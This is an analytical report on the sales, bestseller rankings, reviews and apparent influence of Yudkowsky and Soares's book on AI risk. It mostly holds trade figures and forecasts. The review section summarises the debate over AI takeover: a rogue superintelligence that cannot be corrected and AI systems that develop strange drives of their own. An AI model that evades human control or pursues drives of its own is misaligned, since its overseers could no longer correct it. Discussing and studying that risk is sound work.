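*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* made both of the *New York Times* lists that MIRI's supporters had hoped for. On the lists dated 5 October 2025, which cover the launch week, it was seventh in combined print and e-book nonfiction and eighth in hardcover nonfiction. Matthew McConaughey's *Poems & Prayers* topped the hardcover list. *Hardcover Nonfiction* (2025), from The Bestseller Observatory's archive of the newspaper's rankings, lists the book right after Jill Lepore's history of the US Constitution and Jonathan Haidt's *The Anxious Generation*, and ahead of new books by the musician Mark Ronson and the former senator Joe Manchin.

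MIRI cited the seventh-place ranking in its December review of the year. The combined list also includes paperbacks, so a new hardcover has more competitors there than on the hardcover list. The book's slightly higher rank on the combined list suggests that the e-book sold well.

The book spent one week on the New York Times hardcover nonfiction list and isn't among the fifteen titles in *Hardcover Nonfiction Bestsellers* (2025) for 12 October. It is unlikely to return soon, because it was also missing from Publishers Weekly's list of 25 hardcovers for the week to 4 October.

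It is unclear whether the *Times* printed a dagger beside the book to mark bulk orders, as it had for MacAskill's. The archive shows no dagger beside any title that week, so it may leave them out. There is also no evidence that the book made a British bestseller list. Penguin's description of the British paperback opens by calling it an instant *New York Times* bestseller, and a British publisher would probably have advertised a British ranking instead if it had one.

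### An estimate from BookScan

Neither MIRI nor Little, Brown appears to have published a first-week sales figure, but the trade lists narrow the range. Publishers Weekly's *Hardcover Bestsellers* (2025) puts the book thirteenth in hardcover nonfiction for the week to 20 September, but gives only ranks. Other editions print each title's sales for the week and its total for the year, so subtracting the weekly figure from the total recovers some of the missing numbers.

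*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* ranked thirteenth in its launch week and must have sold fewer copies than David McCullough's *History Matters*, which ranked ninth. According to Publishers Weekly, *History Matters* had sold 15,205 copies by 27 September, 5,988 of them in its second week, which leaves 9,217 for its first.

Lepore's *We the People*, in eleventh place, gives a similar ceiling. It sold 12,185 copies in its first two weeks. In the second week it was outside the top 25, where the last entry sold 3,694 copies, so it sold at least 8,491 in the first.

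The lower limit is rougher and is based on Joseph Nguyen's *Don't Believe Everything You Think*, which ranked fifteenth in the launch week. Its totals in Publishers Weekly for early September and in the later editions imply sales of 10,890 over the two weeks to 20 September, or about 5,400 a week, but nobody outside the trade can see how those sales divided between the two weeks. Still, a fair estimate for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is between 5,400 and 9,200 hardcovers in its first week.

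If BookScan recorded its usual 85% of print sales, the book sold between 6,400 and 10,800 print copies in the United States. That estimate excludes e-books and audiobooks, for which no sales figures are public.

### Thirteenth and eighth in the same week

The book's ranks, thirteenth at *Publishers Weekly* and eighth at the *Times*, are almost entirely consistent. Of the twelve books above it at *Publishers Weekly*, five were cookbooks, diet books or advice, which the *Times* ranks separately. A sixth was Jonathan Cahn's *The Avatar*, a religious title that the *Times* did not place above it in general nonfiction. Removing those six moves the book up to seventh. Haidt's book had been on the *Times* list for 78 weeks and was too old for *Publishers Weekly*'s ranking of new titles. Including it moves Yudkowsky and Soares's book down to eighth, its *Times* rank.

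The book ranked no lower on the *Times* list than its BookScan sales would suggest, so the *Times* probably didn't discount a large share of the campaign's orders as bulk purchases. A small discount might not have changed the book's rank, because the books just below it had sold quite a bit less.

Sales dropped in the second week. The book was outside BookScan's top 25, so it sold fewer than 3,694 hardcovers that week. The table uses the same subtraction to compare it with other books released in its launch week.

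| Book | First week | Second week | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Poems & Prayers* (McConaughey) | 37,030 | 32,348 | 13% |
| *Good Things* (Samin Nosrat) | 22,435 | 11,775 | 48% |
| *The Biblio Diet* (Jordan Rubin and Joshua Axe) | 22,188 | 4,332 | 80% |
| *History Matters* (McCullough) | 9,217 | 5,988 | 35% |
| *We the People* (Lepore) | 8,491–9,217 | 2,968–3,694 | 56–68% |
| *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* | about 5,400–9,200 | under 3,694 | at least 32% |

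A preorder campaign should make sales fall steeply after the first week, since it moves purchases into that week. The figures are consistent with this but don't establish it, because sales of other books also fell sharply. Sales of Lepore's book more than halved, and sales of the book about biblical dieting fell by 80%.

### The targets and the 5,000 preorders

The figure of about 5,000 preorders that Messinger quoted is poorly sourced. It came from a tweet that credited "the q&a", presumably one of MIRI's online sessions for people who had preordered. The tweet didn't date the figure or break it down by country or format. It also claimed that 20,000 more preorders would make the book number one, but 20,000 more hardcover sales would still have left it well behind McConaughey's book.

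If the 5,000 is roughly right, the campaign probably missed the 10,000 preorders that Soares had been told would give the book a good chance of making the list, though it made the list anyway. The campaign also fell short of the 50,000 at which Bensinger thought the book would be the talk of the town, unless a very large number of people bought it in formats that BookScan doesn't count.

The target of ten thousand was cautious for September 2025. In the week after launch, Paul Kingsnorth's *Against the Machine*, another warning about technology, ranked eleventh on the *Times* hardcover list with 4,181 copies recorded by BookScan. Lepore's book kept fifteenth place with at most 3,694. The sales needed to make the list seem to have been similar in launch week, since books by Ronson, Manchin and Mary Roach all made it but not *Publishers Weekly*'s top fifteen, and so probably sold fewer than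 about 5,400 copies each.

These numbers allow a rough test of whether the campaign was decisive. Suppose that 4,000 tracked hardcovers would have been enough for a place on the list in launch week. The book then sold between 1,400 and 5,200 more copies than it needed. The appeal was decisive only if it added at least that many hardcover sales to the first week, from people who would otherwise have bought the book later or not at all. With 5,000 preorders, that is quite possible. But preorders from longtime readers of Yudkowsky who would have bought the book on publication day anyway don't count toward that total, and there were surely many of those. The billboards, interviews and reviews also sold copies that week, and no sales figure separates them from the preorders.

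The campaign's other argument was that early orders would lead to a bigger print run. Publishers Weekly listed an announced printing of 75,000 copies, the same as for several novels due that week. Ronson's memoir, which the book went on to outrank, had an announced printing of 125,000. The 75,000 figure is at least eight times the book's tracked first-week sales, so the publisher evidently wasn't planning around preorders alone. It is unknown whether the summer's orders raised the number.

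Print runs are also a poor guide to sales. Publishers Lunch (2026), a trade newsletter, reported that a reprint would bring another book, *Regime Change*, to 360,000 copies in print, while BookScan had recorded just under 78,000 hardcover sales in the book's first week.

### What the forecasters expected

Before the outcome was known, traders on Manifold put the chance of the book becoming a *New York Times* bestseller in 2025 at 72%. Any category and any place in the top 35 of the online lists counted, so the book would have qualified with a much weaker launch.

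The sceptics had argued from base rates. One trader estimated that a comparable book had a low double-digit percentage chance of making the list, and couldn't see why this one should do so much better. Another pointed out that *Superintelligence* and *What We Owe the Future* had both made it, though *Human Compatible* and *The Precipice*, which also dealt with the dangers of AI and other catastrophes, had not. The first trader thought there were probably at least two failures for every success. This was a reasonable starting point, but the sceptics gave little weight to the large following that had been ordering copies since May.

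Some traders bet on "no" while hoping to be wrong, including one who had staked a thousand. Such bets serve as insurance against disappointment, and may have kept the price a little below what the traders really believed. One correct forecast at 72% is only weak evidence that the market was well calibrated.

No reliable figure for first-year sales has appeared. In early 2026, traders in Manifold's *How many copies of Yudkowsky and Soares' book will be sold* gave a 78% chance to a worldwide total between 20,000 and 99,999 copies, and 18% to one between 100,000 and 499,999. The site's headline estimate of about 202,000 is misleading because it is an average, raised by small leftover bets on sales in the millions, which remain because traders would earn little by betting them down to zero.

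The traders had little evidence except comparisons with other books. One thought *Superintelligence* and Max Tegmark's *Life 3.0* had each sold 50,000 to 100,000 copies in their first year. The same trader guessed, from 253 Goodreads ratings, that Soares's self-published *Replacing Guilt* had sold at most 5,000. These guesses make a total in the tens of thousands plausible, but they aren't sales data.

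### Reviews and interviews

The *Times* had reviewed the book before ranking it. Stephen Marche's scathing review appeared on 27 August, almost three weeks before publication. In the passages that traders on Manifold quoted, Marche repeated the complaint that people who predict AI doom never define words like "intelligence" or "will" and become vague at the crucial moments, and he said the book had all these flaws and more. He compared it to a Scientology manual and said following its tangents was like being trapped with insufferable college acquaintances on their first mushroom trip. In *New Scientist*, Jacob Aron called the book's arguments superficially appealing but fatally flawed.

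The traders disagreed about how much this mattered. One doubted that Marche had read the book closely and expected most people to react differently because they aren't already opposed to the idea that AI might be very dangerous. Another answered that if the authors are right about doom, they have to convince influential people who are hard to convince, and that failing with Marche was a bad sign. Someone else suggested that any attention is good. The book made the list anyway, so the review didn't ruin its sales, but nobody can tell whether it increased or reduced them.

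*More Was Possible*, Clara Collier's review in the magazine *Asterisk*, was more damaging because she shares much of the authors' worry about the risk from superintelligent AI. She found the book more accessible than the authors' earlier writing but less coherent.

Collier's main objection concerns fast takeoff, the idea that AI will jump quickly from below human ability to far above it. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that humanity gets only one real attempt at controlling a superintelligence and can't learn from its mistakes. Collier replied that this follows only if today's systems are too different from the eventual superintelligence to teach researchers anything. If progress is continuous, she argued, people can study weaker systems and correct their errors along the way. She thought the book therefore needed to argue for a sudden jump, but she found only two sentences about it, in the introduction.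 Yudkowsky replied to an earlier version of her essay, saying that his arguments don't depend on fast takeoff, but she was not persuaded.

Collier also questioned the argument that AI will end up with strange drives because it is grown, not crafted. She wrote that Yudkowsky had reached the same conclusion in 2006, when he assumed that programmers would build AI by hand. She suspected that the authors cite facts about modern AI when these help their argument and rely on pure reasoning when they don't. She advised newcomers to read Yudkowsky's old blog posts instead of the book.

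In August, niplav had asked whether the book would advance the debate for people who already knew it, and Collier's review amounts to a no. The review is less useful for judging how well the book works for its intended audience, and Collier admitted that she couldn't begin to guess whether newcomers would find it convincing. She noted that the bloggers Scott Alexander and Zvi Mowshowitz recommended the book to general readers while disagreeing with parts of it.

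MIRI described journalists' responses as polarised, with some calling the book a must-read and others dismissing it. Audible and the *New Yorker* put it on their lists of the year's best books, and the American edition's product page also cites lists from the *Guardian* and *Booklist*. Public supporters ranged from Whoopi Goldberg to Steve Bannon. The authors appeared on many podcasts, including Ezra Klein's and Sam Harris's, and MIRI says their appearances have had millions of viewers. Even the low end of that claim would mean that far more people heard the argument in an interview than bought the book in its first week.

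Apple Books lists a 2026 Dutch translation, *Als iemand dit bouwt, gaat iedereen dood*. Vintage scheduled the British paperback, priced at £12.99, for 17 September 2026, a year and a day after the American launch. Trade hardcovers routinely get a paperback edition after a year, so the paperback is only weak evidence of how well the first edition sold.

### Signs of influence

In December 2025, MIRI thought it was too early to judge the book's impact with confidence, but it saw promising signs. It said mainstream reporting on the AI industry now routinely mentioned the possibility of rogue superintelligence. Strangers and friends seemed more aware of the issue and took it more seriously, especially when they heard about it from sources they already trusted. MIRI also found conversations with policymakers more productive than a year earlier, and said several members of Congress had told it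 that the book had a valuable impact on their thinking.

The remark about Congress is the most direct evidence that the book reached its intended audience, but it is second-hand. MIRI did not name the members or describe anything they had done differently, and people who meet an author's colleagues have a reason to be polite about the book. MIRI wrote that it remained to be seen how much of this would turn into action.

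The broader change in coverage is even harder to attribute to the book. AI companies were openly racing to build superintelligence in 2025, and journalists would have written more about the danger anyway. MIRI offered no survey or before-and-after comparison. Its hiring plans for 2026 included someone to measure which communications and arguments were working, which suggests it knew it lacked such measurements.

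Timing helps a little in separating the effect of the preorders from that of other publicity. Marche's review and the endorsements from Bernanke and Shanahan came before the book had a rank, so the bestseller list can't have caused them. The list could have influenced what came later, such as interview bookings and orders from shops. MIRI's December appeal for donations introduced the book as "now a New York Times bestseller", and the publishers put the same credential at the top of their descriptions. The label was therefore a benefit of the campaign, although nobody has measured how many readers or officials it persuaded.

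MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports that the fundraiser brought in $1.8 million from about 350 donors and another $1.6 million in matching funds, together a little over half of the $6 million target. Of the donors, 195 were new, and they gave 38% of the money before matching. Some of the new donors had probably read the book. But MIRI had not run a fundraiser since 2019, so others may have become interested in AI risk at any time in the six years since, a period that includes the release of ChatGPT.

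Two much larger gifts followed in early 2026. An anonymous donor gave $2.9 million to complete the fundraising target, and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, gave $10 million, more than MIRI spent in all of 2025. MIRI did not say whether either gift was connected to the book.
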